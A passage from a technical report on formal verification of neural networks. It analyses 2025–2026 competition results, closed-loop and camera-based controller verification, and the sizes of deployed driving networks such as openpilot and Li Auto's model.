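| VGG-16 | 18 | 17 | 1 | 0 | nnenum, 15 |

Instances with small networks and few varying inputs were relatively easy to decide. Three tools decided all 186 ACAS Xu instances, and six of the seven decided all 62 Collins RUL instances.

In the regular track, α,β-CROWN decided 2,575 of 2,699 instances, or 95%. That percentage is high in large part because 40% of the instances came from safeNLP, whose networks have only about 4,000 parameters. In the extended track, α,β-CROWN decided 606 of 749 instances, or 81%. The competition score doesn't show how many instances remain undecided, because the best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points regardless of how many it decides. In one version of the results, α,β-CROWN scored 1,600 out of 1,600 even though it left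 124 regular-track instances undecided.

Finding a counterexample is very different from proving a property, because a counterexample is a single input, which a tool can often find by ordinary gradient search without computing any limits. On TinyImageNet, α,β-CROWN needed about 7.8 seconds for a typical counterexample, including about 6 seconds of start-up time. All six instances of Collins Aerospace, the benchmark with by far the most inputs, had counterexamples, so its results don't show that anyone can verify a network with 1.2 million varying inputs. The traffic sign results contain no proofs either, and 43 of the 45 properties turned out to be false. The traffic sign networks restrict most of their weights to +1 and −1 and therefore take less compute to run.

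Kaulen and colleagues publish two versions of the results because the same counterexample can violate a property on one machine and narrowly fail to violate it on another. One version requires the violation to reappear exactly when the organisers rerun the input, and the other allows an error of one millionth. The tables here use the tolerant version. α,β-CROWN has the same counts in both versions, but some of the other tools' proofs are counted in only one.

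The benchmark SoundnessBench shows why the tolerant version is more believable. Each of its 50 instances contains a deliberately hidden counterexample, so any proof must be wrong. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples. NeuralSAT found 30 but reported 12 proofs, and CORA reported 18 proofs. The strict version counts these false proofs, together 30, as correct, while the tolerant version penalises them. The network has 1.7 million parameters and about 12,000 inputs, so it resembles the image classifiers for which proofs matter most.

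NNV's answers need the most care. On CIFAR-100 it reported proofs for 190 of the 200 instances, far more than any other tool, and the strict version ranks it first. But α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29 instances, so at least 19 of NNV's proofs must conflict with a counterexample. The tolerant version penalises NNV for 19 wrong proofs. NNV therefore reported proofs for all 171 instances with no known counterexample, and for 19 of the 29 false ones, about two thirds.

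One of NNV's methods gives only a probabilistic guarantee, which holds with a stated probability rather than for every input. Its developers don't specify where they used it, but the CIFAR-100 results seem to come from this method. NNV also reported proofs for 71 of the 72 Yolo instances. No tool found a counterexample on that benchmark, so nothing contradicts those answers, but they may be only probabilistic, unlike the other tools' proofs. The table therefore leaves out NNV's results on both benchmarks.

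The Yolo property is fairly weak. The network divides the picture into a 13×13 grid and predicts five boxes for each cell, with a confidence score and a class for each box. The property holds if, for every permitted change to the picture, at least one box still detects the same object with enough confidence. A network can satisfy the property and still detect objects that aren't there.

### The VGG-16 proofs

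α,β-CROWN decided every instance of VGG-16, which has almost forty times as many parameters as the TinyImageNet network. nnenum proved 14 of the properties and PyRAT 13, both without a GPU. These results might suggest that verifiers can handle a full-sized image classifier.

How much the 17 proofs show depends on how many pixels could vary, and Kaulen and colleagues don't break the proofs down by that number. If the 18 instances range from a single pixel to the full picture, α,β-CROWN decided at least one in which every pixel could vary, but that might have been the one with the counterexample.

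The much smaller CORA benchmark consists of seven-layer, 1,750-neuron classifiers for digits and photographs, and its properties let every input value vary. Of its 180 instances, α,β-CROWN refuted 131, proved 22 and left 27 open, so it failed to settle more than half of the 49 it didn't refute. nnenum proved 19. Both tools did much better on VGG-16, which has over 100 times as many parameters and several thousand times as many neurons.

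The most likely explanation is that most of the VGG-16 instances involve few pixels, which keeps most neurons stable and the bound matrices small. The time limits may also have helped. With only 18 instances, VGG-16 could have allowed an average of 20 minutes each, while the CORA benchmark's designers chose a short limit to encourage fast verification. The 17 proofs show that tools can process a network of this size and prove something about it within minutes, but not that they could prove its robustness to small changes across an ordinary photograph.

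### Is there a limit at 10 million parameters?

*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, a 2025 survey by Childress, Collyer and Knapp of malicious structures hidden in networks, describes formal verification as promising but held back by scale and complexity. A single cutoff, such as verifiers failing above about 10 million parameters, would be a convenient way to quantify this.

The 2025 results don't fit such a limit. At least four benchmarks include networks with more than 10 million parameters: NN4Sys, cGAN, the lattice networks and VGG-16. α,β-CROWN decided all 265 of their instances. Some of those instances use smaller networks, but all 18 in the VGG-16 benchmark use the full network of 138 million parameters.

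Across both tracks, α,β-CROWN left 267 instances unsolved. Eleven belong to Yolo, whose size is uncertain, and the other 256 belong to benchmarks whose largest network has 7.4 million parameters. Seventy-five of those involve vision transformers with at most 76,000 parameters. Another 49 come from Relusplitter, which deliberately makes stable neurons unstable and whose largest network has 625,000 parameters.

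Verifiers can also fail on very small networks. The cersyve benchmark tests whether a safety condition for a simulated control task holds across the whole range of possible states, not only near one example. Its networks have at most 4,000 parameters and 2 to 6 inputs. α,β-CROWN proved all six true properties, but PyRAT proved only two and NNV none. The SAT ReLU benchmark consists of random 3-SAT problems translated into networks of at most 35,000 parameters, much as in the NP-completeness proof. Three tools solved all 100 instances, but PyRAT and nnenum each proved only 9 of the 50 true properties.

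A limit of 10 million parameters is more plausible for networks in which thousands of inputs vary at once. TinyImageNet has 137 proofs at 3.6 million parameters, and Metaroom has 94 on networks of up to 7.4 million. But the apparent limit partly reflects which benchmarks people entered, because none apart from Yolo has thousands of varying inputs and a network between 7.4 million and 138 million parameters. The competition therefore can't show where in that range the tools would begin to fail, which would also depend on how the network was trained and how much each input could change.

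Even among the image classifiers, larger problems were sometimes easier to decide. The TinyImageNet instances have three times as many varying inputs as the CIFAR-100 instances, and the networks are similar in size. Yet α,β-CROWN decided 87.5% of the TinyImageNet instances and only 64.5% of the CIFAR-100 ones.

The 32 lattice instances appear to be four from each of eight network sizes, in ascending order. The last four count as solved because they had counterexamples, not because a property was proved. If the order is as it appears, nobody proved a property of the 67-million-parameter networks in 2025, and the largest lattice network with a proof would be one size down. That network would have about 39 million parameters, since parameter counts in this family grow roughly with the fourth power of the network's size setting. α,β-CROWN needed 12 seconds for it.

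### How the choice of instances affects the results

The percentages cover only instances that the benchmark designers selected, and some of this selection makes verifiers look worse than they are. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the designers removed every picture that basic CROWN could already verify. Suppose CROWN can prove robustness for 60 of 100 pictures. The filter removes those 60, and a better verifier that proves half of the remaining 40 scores 50%, although it could have proved 80 of the original 100. For the vision transformers, the designers also removed nearly all the pictures for which they could find a counterexample, so the 200 instances are mostly neither easy to verify nor easy to falsify.

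The networks are often easier to verify than the ones people would normally use. The vision transformers have two or three layers, and their designers replaced layer normalisation, a standard operation, with a simpler one. These networks classify only about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly, so few people would want to deploy them, even with a valid proof of robustness. The CIFAR-100 designers kept only two of the four networks in their 2022 version, to reduce the benchmark's complexity.

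Training also affects how hard a network is to verify. Training for the CIFAR-100 benchmark used CROWN itself, which favours networks with tight bounds. Training for the Yolo benchmark used pictures altered to cause mistakes and a penalty that keeps the weights small. The CORA benchmark includes networks trained in the standard way and networks trained with two methods meant to make verification easier. A network of the same size trained only for accuracy would probably be harder to verify.

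The permitted changes can be very small. In Metaroom, α,β-CROWN decided 99 of 100 instances on fairly large networks, but the camera moves by only about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a few ten-thousandths of a degree. A robot's camera moves much further than that between two frames.

Who designs the benchmarks also matters. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 25, some with collaborators, including CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, Yolo and the vision transformers. Its members know those networks well, which could favour their tool. But their filter removes the pictures that their basic method can verify, and other tools might have found those easy too. These effects work in opposite directions, and the results don't show which is larger.

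Short time limits understate what a verifier could prove in a few hours, though perhaps by less than one would expect. Most of α,β-CROWN's TinyImageNet proofs took between 10 and 25 seconds, and few took longer than 40, although the limit was 100. If many more proofs needed only slightly more time, one would expect more to finish close to the limit, so doubling it would probably add only a few. Much longer runs can still succeed on some problems. The quadrotor proof took 22 hours, more than three times the six hours that the rules allow for an entire benchmark.

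## Network sizes in closed-loop verification

Closed-loop studies use much smaller networks than VNN-COMP does. In the 2026 edition of ARCH-COMP's category for neural network controllers, the largest controller with known layer sizes has about 67,600 parameters, roughly 1/2,000 as many as VGG-16. No tool proved that controller's safety property for the full set of starting states. At every control step, a closed-loop verifier has to bound both the controller's output and the motion of the machine it controls, and any looseness in those bounds carries over to the next step.

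### How the error accumulates

Closed-loop verifiers compute a set that encloses the reachable set, which contains all the states a system can get to from its initial set. They usually work forward, one control period at a time:

1. Start with a set of possible states, such as a range for each position and speed.
2. Compute limits on the controller's outputs over that whole set, by bound propagation or a similar method.
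3. Enclose every path that the plant's differential equations allow during one control period, with the controller's output anywhere within those limits.
4. Check that the enclosure avoids the unsafe states, take the states possible at the end of the period as the new starting set, and repeat.

The enclosure in step 3 has to cover the whole period, because a vehicle could clip an obstacle between two controller updates.

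Even when every calculation is sound, the result can become useless after a few dozen steps. Suppose a controller pushes a position x back towards zero by choosing u = −x, and each control step changes x by 0.1u. The new position is

x + 0.1u = x − 0.1x = 0.9x,

so a starting range of ±1 shrinks to ±0.9 after one step and to ±0.005 after 50. Plain intervals ignore the connection between x and u, just as they do between neurons, so they add ±0.1 to ±1 and get ±1.1 after one step and ±117 after 50, which is more than 20,000 times too wide.

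Current tools avoid most of this by keeping u as a formula in x. CROWN-Reach, which extends α,β-CROWN to controllers, combines CROWN's linear bounds with Taylor models. A Taylor model describes the plant's motion with a polynomial in the starting state, plus an interval for the remaining error. Each step still adds some overestimation. If this widens the set by 1% per step and the controller does nothing to shrink it, the set is 1.6 times its true width after 50 steps and 145 times after 500.

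Simplifying the shape of the set also adds slack. If a square of possible states turns by 45° in one step, the smallest upright box around it is 1.41 times as wide as the square. A tool that draws a new box after each of 50 such turns ends up with a box 33 million times too wide, although the true square never grew. A wider set also tends to make more of the controller's neurons unstable, which loosens the limits on its outputs and widens the next set further.

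The usual remedy is to split the initial set and verify each piece separately, since the approximations are tighter on small pieces. But cutting each of d state dimensions into n parts gives n^d pieces to verify. With ten parts per dimension, that is 100 pieces for two dimensions, a million for six and a trillion for twelve.

### Controllers in ARCH-COMP 2026

Four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) took part in 2026, on the same 12 benchmarks as the year before. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the controllers as fairly simple, with no more than a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. Most have far fewer than a thousand neurons.

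The cruise controller takes five numbers, such as the distance to the car ahead, and has five hidden layers of 20 neurons:

(5×20 + 20) + 4×(20×20 + 20) + (20 + 1) = 1,821 parameters.

The quadrotor controller takes 12 numbers, has three hidden layers of 64 neurons, and sets three control inputs:

(12×64 + 64) + 2×(64×64 + 64) + (64×3 + 3) = 9,347 parameters.

The spacecraft docking controller takes a position and a velocity in the plane and has two hidden layers of 256 neurons:

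(4×256 + 256) + (256×256 + 256) + (256×2 + 2) = 67,586 parameters.

The table gives the time each tool needed for a proof. It leaves out immrax, which treats the controller as updating continuously instead of at fixed intervals and therefore solves slightly different problems.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 1,821 | 50 | 3 s | 3 s | 0.5 s |
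| Navigation, standard controller | 4,610 | 30 | 412 s | 135 s | not proved |
| Navigation, robust controller | 4,610 | 30 | 2 s | 22 s | 8 s |
| Attitude control | 8,963 | 30 | 5 s | 3 s | 7 s |
| Quadrotor | 9,347 | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s | not proved |
| Spacecraft docking | 67,586 | 40 | not proved | no result listed | not proved |
| CartPole | not given | 500 | smaller initial set only, 227 s | not proved | no result listed |

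(CROWN-Reach's results list has no entry for CartPole but has an undecided one for "Balancing", which is presumably the same benchmark.)

Network size explains little of this. The attitude controller, which turns a rigid body in space, and the quadrotor controller both have three hidden layers of 64 neurons. All three tools finished attitude control within 8 seconds. On the quadrotor, CORA took 33 seconds, CROWN-Reach took almost an hour, and JuliaReach gave no answer. The quadrotor has 12 state variables, while the attitude benchmark has six. Six of the quadrotor's variables start anywhere in a range 0.8 wide, compared with 0.01 for the attitude benchmark's variables. JuliaReach proved the quadrotor property only after its developers cut each of those six ranges to a hundredth of its width, which leaves a trillionth of the original volume of starting states.

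CROWN-Reach kept the full initial set and split it into 8×8×8×2 = 1,024 subsets by dividing three of the six ranges into eight parts and a fourth in half. Dividing all six into eight parts would have made 262,144 subsets. The published description of the competition server lists a 64-core processor and no GPU, so CROWN-Reach may have run without the hardware that best suits its method. The ranking of the tools also changes between benchmarks. On a double pendulum, CROWN-Reach needed 67 seconds and JuliaReach 825, while CORA, the fastest on the quadrotor, neither proved nor disproved the property.

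The two navigation controllers both steer a simple robot around an obstacle to a goal, have two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and differ only in training. The developers trained the standard controller by ordinary reinforcement learning and the robust one on whole sets of states at once, a form of certified training. CORA verified the robust controller about 180 times faster than the standard one. CROWN-Reach needed 25 subsets for the robust controller and 640 for the standard one.

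CartPole, a pole balanced on a moving cart, is hard to verify because of its control frequency, according to Sasaki and colleagues. The controller updates every 0.02 seconds and the property runs to 10 seconds, so a verifier has to analyze 500 control steps. It must then show that the cart's position and the pole's angle are within 0.001 of zero at the end. CORA verified this only after its developers reduced the initial range in each of the four dimensions to 40% of its original width, which left 2.6% of the original volume.

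The timing of controller updates can change whether a network meets its specification, as well as how hard it is to verify. In the single pendulum benchmark, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved that a controller updating every 0.05 seconds brings the pendulum into the required range. The same network fails when it updates continuously, as immrax assumes, because a simulation from one corner of the initial set misses that range.

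Docking is less clear-cut. Sasaki and colleagues blame the specification, the only nonlinear one in the competition, which lets the spacecraft move faster when it is further away:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance.

The initial set comes close to breaking this rule from the start. At its nearest corner, the speed is 0.396 and the limit is 0.403, so overestimating the speed by less than 2% is enough to spoil the proof. JuliaReach succeeded when its developers halved the range of velocities, which lowers the highest starting speed to 0.198. But CORA's developers report that their reachable set explodes over time, although simulations look stable. That would prevent a proof even if the specification were linear. Since docking also has the largest controller in the table, network size may well be part of the problem.

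The VerticalCAS collision avoidance benchmark is difficult to verify because the pilot's responses can vary. Every second, one of nine networks, each with 1,949 parameters, issues an advisory, and the pilot can respond to many of the advisories with any of three accelerations. Ten steps therefore allow up to 3^10 = 59,049 sequences of choices. The organisers allowed verification under either of two fixed strategies, in which the pilot always picks the middle acceleration or always picks the worst one. The tools reported proofs and counterexamples for these strategies, but a proof for the middle strategy doesn't cover a pilot who responds differently.

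### Putting a camera in the loop

All these controllers receive the state directly as a few numbers. For a controller that works from camera images, the verifier also needs a model of what the camera sees. According to *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024), no established method describes the range of possible real-world images mathematically.

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso et al., 2021) replaced the camera with a neural network that generates images. (This is Sydney Katz, not Guy Katz of Reluplex.) The image generator is part of a conditional generative adversarial network (cGAN), in which it learns to produce images for a given state while a second network learns to tell them from real ones. The generator also takes a few numbers, called latents, that account for differences between images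 of the same state. The generator and the network under test are joined into a single network with only a few inputs, as in VNN-COMP's cGAN benchmark, so the methods for state-based controllers apply again.

The test case is a small aircraft taxiing down a runway at 5 metres per second, with a camera on its wing. The controller receives a greyscale image of 8×16 pixels and estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and how far its heading is off. A simple formula turns these estimates into a steering angle. The generator takes the same two state variables and two latent variables as inputs, so four inputs replace 128 pixels.

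Katz, Corso and colleagues trained a larger convolutional generator, then trained a plain ReLU network with four hidden layers of 256 neurons to imitate it, so that verification would be feasible. They divided each of the two state variables into 128 parts, which gave 16,384 cells, and computed the range of steering angles for every cell. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it if its heading error is reasonably small. From headings within 10 degrees of the centreline, the reachable set shrinks within 16 seconds to a small region near the middle of the runway and stays there. Cells near the edge with the aircraft pointing outwards remained undecided, and in many of them the aircraft probably can't turn in time.

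Such a proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so Katz, Corso and colleagues searched for the closest image it could produce to each of their 10,000 training images, and used the distances to compare generators. The check is useful, but the training images all came from a flight simulator and from one 200-metre stretch of one runway, so it can't detect a shadow or skid mark that was never in the data.

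### Longer horizons and larger images

The 2021 method was also very conservative, because it combined each cell's range of steering angles with its range of states as if the two were independent, then rounded the result up to whole grid cells after every step. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) illustrates this with a small grid, where the method marks all nine cells as reachable after two steps, although the true set would fit into fewer than three.

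Cai and colleagues reduced the first error by composition, which attaches the plant's equations to the network so that the verifier bounds the next state directly. The verifier can then use the connection between state and steering angle. This sometimes fails because the taxiing equations contain a tangent, and the bounds become infinite if a loose enclosure lets the steering angle reach 90 degrees. For ReLU networks of moderate size, they instead analyzed the network exactly and then applied a separate reachability method to the plant.

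Unrolling reduced the rounding error by joining several control steps into one large network and rounding only at the end. This makes the network deeper, and each step adds a new set of latents as inputs because the surroundings may change between steps. Unrolling was still worthwhile on the taxiing problem, where the final reachable set was 175% larger with the old method than with the new one.

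Cai and colleagues' second test was an emergency braking system, whose colour images contain 32×32×3 = 3,072 values, 24 times as many as the taxiing images. With the older method, they couldn't prove a single state safe. With composition and unrolling, they verified parts of the state space. They describe this as the first reachability analysis of a closed loop with convolutional and transformer layers.

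The most complete results so far are from September 2026. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) returns to the braking system with a controller that updates 20 times a second for 238 steps, or 11.9 seconds. The car starts up to 60 metres from a stationary obstacle at up to 30 metres per second. A 100×100 grid divides these starting states into 10,000 cells, each 0.6 metres by 0.3 metres per second. For each cell, the verifier has to show that the car stops in time from every state in it and for every image the generator can produce.

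| System and method | Cells proved safe | Cells with a failure | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale, Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale, Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour, Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The large number of failures is weak evidence against the controller. The braking constants imply that even full braking would come too late in about 32% of the grid. One failing trajectory is also enough for a whole cell to count as a failure.

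Akinwande and colleagues start by simulating thousands of trajectories from each cell, which finds nearly all the failures with little computation. They then compute forward reachable sets, split undecided cells into as many as 36 smaller ones (144 in three cases), and try unrolling. Unrolling settled only three cells, and the researchers don't yet know why. The last step, backward analysis, proved safety for 3,774 of the 6,536 safe greyscale cells. It computes the forward set for only part of the time and separately encloses all the states from which the car could still crash in the time remaining. If the two sets don't overlap, the cell is safe, and neither calculation has to run for the full 238 steps.

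About 1,030 of the 1,043 GPU-hours went on cells that the earlier method had left undecided, an average of 16 minutes per cell on an Nvidia H100. In the colour version, the researchers have yet to analyse 1,822 of the 1,825 undecided cells. They estimate that finishing will take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total if the computing time follows the greyscale pattern, in which the last 20% of cells took more than five times as long as the first 80%.

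### What the generated images leave out

The only version of the braking system that anyone has fully verified uses a cGAN that is a rather poor substitute for the car's camera. The complete greyscale proof covers every image the cGAN can produce, but those images reproduce the average brightness of the scene and lose most of its structure. They scored 0.449 against held-out simulator images on a standard similarity measure, where 1 means identical. This score may somewhat understate the cGAN's quality, because its training data is unpublished and may have come from different scenes.

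For the colour version, Akinwande and colleagues trained their own generator, which they call a stochastic world model. It takes the car's distance and speed and one latent variable, the sun's altitude, which ranges from 0 to 90 degrees. It scored 0.823 on the same measure with 28,591 parameters, while the older colour generator scored 0.489 with 3.86 million. They couldn't use the older generator because the verification problem didn't fit in GPU memory.

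A proof is easier to interpret when the latent has a physical meaning. The range of ±0.01 for each of the cGAN's four latents doesn't correspond to any particular range of lighting or weather, whereas a proof for the new generator holds for any sun altitude in its range. It holds even if the altitude jumps between control steps, which doesn't happen in reality. But sun altitude is the only environmental condition that varies, so the proof doesn't account for rain or a dirty lens. The training images also came from a single simulated town, and no formal result connects the generated images to those of a real camera.

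Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) went further in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* by removing the latents. Their generator produces exactly one 96×96 greyscale image for each state. This makes verification much easier, and the computed safety margins were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a cGAN across a braking system and three standard control tasks. But the proof doesn't cover changes in lighting or anything else in the surroundings. They trained the generator partly to produce images that lead the controller to take the same actions as real images do, so its accuracy depends on the particular controller.

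Geng and colleagues' splitting method addresses the n^d problem. Halving all four dimensions of a CartPole cell makes 16 new cells, while halving one makes two. Their method tries halving each dimension in turn, simulates a trajectory from the centre of each half, and splits along the dimension where the controller's actions differ most. This can select the cart's speed, which a single image doesn't show but which affects all later images. Within a budget of 800 seconds, the method left 8.18% of the initial set undecided, compared with 21.88% for halving every dimension. The proof covers 20 steps, or 0.4 seconds of balancing.

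Another approach leaves images out of the proof. A contract bounds the perception network's error, for example by requiring its distance estimate to always be within one metre of the truth. The verifier considers every estimate in that range and has to bound only the small network that turns the estimate into a braking command. The result still depends on the perception network satisfying the contract on real images. An average error measured on test images doesn't bound the worst case, and a proof in the same sense would require a formal specification of real images.

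A probabilistic abstraction replaces the fixed error limit with the frequencies of different errors, and so gives a probability of staying safe. Small failure rates add up over many steps. If an estimate stays within its limit 99.9% of the time and errors are independent, it has a 79% chance of staying within the limit for all 238 steps of the braking problem. Errors from one camera on one road are unlikely to be independent, so the real figure could be quite different.

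Researchers including Hsieh and colleagues and Santa Cruz and Shoukry have also built formal models of the perception process. Geng and colleagues find that models based on geometry work well in structured settings such as runway landing and lane keeping but work poorly elsewhere. Akinwande and colleagues argue that the existing alternatives to cGANs either miss the variation in real images or are too hard to verify in a closed loop. Their argument partly serves to support their own method, but the small images in all these studies suggest that nobody has found an easy way around the problem.

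### Network sizes with a camera

These are the sizes of the networks in the image-based loops. The parameter counts in the last row are calculated from the layer sizes that Geng and colleagues give.

| System | Values per image | Inputs to the generator | Generator parameters | Controller parameters | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft taxiing | 128 | 4 | 232,000 | not given | 16 s, then indefinitely |
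| Braking, greyscale | 1,024 | 5 | 430,000 | more than 122,000 | 238 steps |
| Braking, colour | 3,072 | 3 | 29,000 | 220,000 | 238 steps |
| Four systems of Geng and colleagues | 9,216 | 2 | 31,000 | 37,000 | 20 steps |

The braking controllers consist of a perception network that estimates the distance and a second network, with about 122,000 parameters, that chooses the braking command. In the colour version, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the benchmark's original perception network, which has 1.73 million parameters, with a convolutional one of 98,000. The original uses attention, the central operation in transformers, and verifiers are still inefficient at computing bounds on its output.

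They also measured how much that replacement helped. They ran their method for about 10 GPU-hours with each of three perception networks, using the same generator and starting from the same block of 100 cells. With the convolutional network, it proved 120 cells safe (it finished the block and went on to others), at about five minutes per cell. With an attention network of similar size, 112,000 parameters, it proved 55 cells safe, at 11 minutes each. With the original network, it proved 10, at nearly an hour each.

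The two attention networks provide the clearest evidence here that size itself makes verification harder, because they have the same task, images and type of network. The larger one has about 15 times as many parameters, and each of its proofs took roughly five times as much computation. A carmaker would prefer the larger network because its average distance error was 0.166 metres, compared with 0.383 for the smaller one.

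## Network sizes in deployed systems

The largest perception network in those braking experiments has 1.73 million parameters, which would be small for a real car. The American company comma.ai's driver assistance system, openpilot, uses networks with about 33 million parameters in total to drive. The Chinese carmaker Li Auto says the model in its vehicles has more than 4 billion parameters.

Both figures are less certain than those for the competition networks. Anyone can download a VNN-COMP network and count its parameters. A company usually gives a round number, which may cover one network or several. A company that advertises intelligent cars also has a reason to quote a large number. Outsiders' estimates are even less reliable, partly because outsiders can easily mistake a network that runs in a data centre for one that runs in the car.

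A network's purpose also matters. A fielded network runs in customers' vehicles, engineers build a prototype with a product in mind, and a study only tests an idea. Some of the most exact parameter counts are for networks that have never been fielded.

### openpilot

openpilot is unusually easy to examine because comma publishes both its code and its driving networks. It runs on a small device at the windscreen and adds automatic steering, acceleration and braking to production cars of many makes. The driver has to stay attentive and ready to take over. *openpilot 0.10*, one of comma's release announcements, mentions a fleet of 20,000 users, so the system is clearly fielded.

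Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, tested two versions of the driving networks with 500 users, who made 87,073 trips over about two months, with openpilot engaged for about half the distance. The networks controlled only the steering in that trial, while a conventional cruise control managed the speed. In comma's Experimental mode, the networks also accelerate and brake.

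According to *comma.ai openpilot Codebase Analysis* (2026), an outsider's description of the software, the networks come as ONNX files. VNN-COMP uses the same format, so counting the parameters is straightforward. comma's own figure is indirect. In 2026 the company launched a driving model with 1 billion parameters for an add-on graphics card, and said that this was 30 times as many as in its latest model for the ordinary device. The ordinary model therefore has about

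1,000,000,000 / 30 ≈ 33 million parameters.

Both of comma's numbers are round, so the true count could be several million higher or lower. At 33 million parameters, openpilot's networks have about a quarter as many as VGG-16 and nine times as many as the TinyImageNet network in VNN-COMP.

The 33 million presumably cover two networks that run in sequence. The first is a FastViT, an image network that combines convolution with the attention operation of transformers. It condenses the camera pictures into 1,024 numbers, called features. The second, a small transformer, takes the features from the last two seconds, at five sets per second, and outputs a desired steering curvature and acceleration.

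The first network also predicts lane lines and road edges, but openpilot only displays them. Goff and colleagues state that the steering policy never uses them. *Certified Control* (2021) tested a monitor that checked openpilot's lane lines with classical image processing. It describes the monitor as a more realistic target for formal verification than the lane-finding network, which had around 26 convolutional and 7 fully connected layers. In the present design, a proof that the lane lines are correct would not establish that the car steers correctly.

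Verifying the second network alone would involve a main input of 10 × 1,024 = 10,240 values, not many more than the 9,408 of the TinyImageNet benchmark. But nobody knows what range of features corresponds to, for example, a stopped lorry ahead. A proof would therefore have to include the first network too, or assume something unproved about its output.

During training, comma adds noise to the features so that they can carry only about 700 bits of information. This is meant to stop the second network from exploiting flaws in the simulated pictures it learns from. The noise doesn't obviously make the verification problem smaller, because all 1,024 feature values can still vary.

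Attention is another obstacle, as it was with the far smaller vision transformers in VNN-COMP. *openpilot 0.10.3* describes a change to the second network that lets its attention layer work with histories of different lengths. If comma ever varies the length in the car, each length will need its own proof. A common file format doesn't guarantee that a tool can handle the network. The tool descriptions that Kaulen and colleagues reproduce list transformers among the networks α,β-CROWN and PyRAT support, but describe nnenum as a verifier for ReLU networks.

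A third network monitors the driver. It takes a single greyscale image of 1440×960 pixels, or 1,382,400 values, and its estimates include head position and gaze direction. It doesn't steer, but if it fails, an inattentive driver could go unnoticed. Besides its driving networks, openpilot relies for safety on a separate microcontroller with conventional code, which limits how sharply the system can steer and disengages it when the driver brakes.

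### Networks that never leave the data centre

comma's largest network isn't in the car. *openpilot 0.11* describes a world model with 2 billion parameters, which generates driving videos. The driving policy practises in these videos, and the world model responds to each of its actions with the next picture. Another network, with 150 million parameters, compresses the pictures and reconstructs them. In their earlier experiments, Goff and colleagues had used world models of 250 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters.

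*comma.ai openpilot Codebase Analysis* lists the 2-billion-parameter model as shipped in openpilot 0.11. But according to comma's announcement, that model is the simulator used to train the policy, which is a small network. The simulator is about 60 times as large as the network in the car.

comma has a reason to keep the policy smaller than the simulator. A policy that is too powerful can learn to recognise the simulator's flaws and use them to predict the right answer, which doesn't help on a real road. The company expects a policy not to do this as long as it is smaller than the world model. Other developers may have different reasons for training with larger networks than they deploy, such as the power and memory available in a car.

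The 1-billion-parameter driving model runs only in cars whose owners buy a $799 kit that includes a desktop graphics card. According to comma, the model takes 100 times as much computation as the ordinary one and has 30 times as many parameters. Each parameter is therefore used in more than three times as many calculations on average, perhaps because the network applies the same weights at more positions. If so, its neuron count has grown by a larger factor than its parameter count.

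### Carmakers and suppliers

Li Auto's chief executive, Li Xiang, said on an earnings call that the company's on-vehicle model has more than 4 billion parameters, according to KrASIA's *China's automakers race toward large AI models for assisted driving*. He said this was ten times as many as the company's previous end-to-end model, so that model must have had about 400 million. An end-to-end model goes from sensor data to a driving plan without separate, hand-designed stages.

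Alongside that earlier model, Li Auto ran a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, as a slower second system in the same car. The tenfold comparison seems to leave out this second model, so the total number of parameters in the car probably grew by less than a factor of ten.

KrASIA also reports that industry insiders expect Li Auto's model to reach around 7 billion parameters once the company's own chip arrives, and it mentions a 7-billion-parameter on-vehicle model at another company. The insiders' figure deserves less weight than the chief executive's statement about the present model because it is an outside estimate of a future product.

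Even if the 4 billion figure is accurate, it does not show how much of the network processes each picture. Some large models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each calculation uses only some of the weights. A vision-language-action model, which adds driving commands to pictures and text, may also use many of its parameters for language. A verifier would still have to handle every part that can influence the steering, which could be anything from a small fraction of the model to all of it.

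Comma's 33 million parameters and Li Auto's 4 billion are not good evidence of the size of the networks that Tesla, Waymo, Wayve, Mobileye and XPeng use, since each of those companies develops its own driving system. The two figures differ by a factor of about 120, although both systems assist a driver who remains in the car. Any general claim about the size of driving networks has to allow for at least that much variation.

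NVIDIA offers a larger model, Alpamayo 1.5, for research and development. It has 10 billion parameters and outputs a planned path and a written account of its reasoning. It needs a graphics card with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, the same amount as the card α,β-CROWN used in the 2025 competition. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take 20 gigabytes, which would leave a verifier about 4 gigabytes on such a card for everything else. Alpamayo 1.5 is an example of what suppliers are offering carmakers, but it is not evidence that any car on sale runs a network this large.

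Some new driving networks are smaller. *AutoE2E* (2026) presents a research model with 79,906,522 parameters, intended to run in real time in a vehicle, and compares it with driving models of about 4 billion and 10 billion parameters. This count is far more exact than Li Auto's because it comes from building the network and adding up its components. The model has not been deployed in a fleet.

The component list shows where the parameters are. The part that turns pictures from six cameras into a map of the car's surroundings has 78.3 million of them, or 98%. This includes 23.5 million for a ResNet-50, a standard image network, and 15.4 million for the map's learned starting values:

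300 × 200 cells × 256 numbers per cell = 15,360,000.

The recurrent network that plans the path has only about 836,000 parameters. (The perception part and the 1.4 million parameters that the developers trained for path planning add up to 165,000 fewer than the total, so the list isn't quite complete.)

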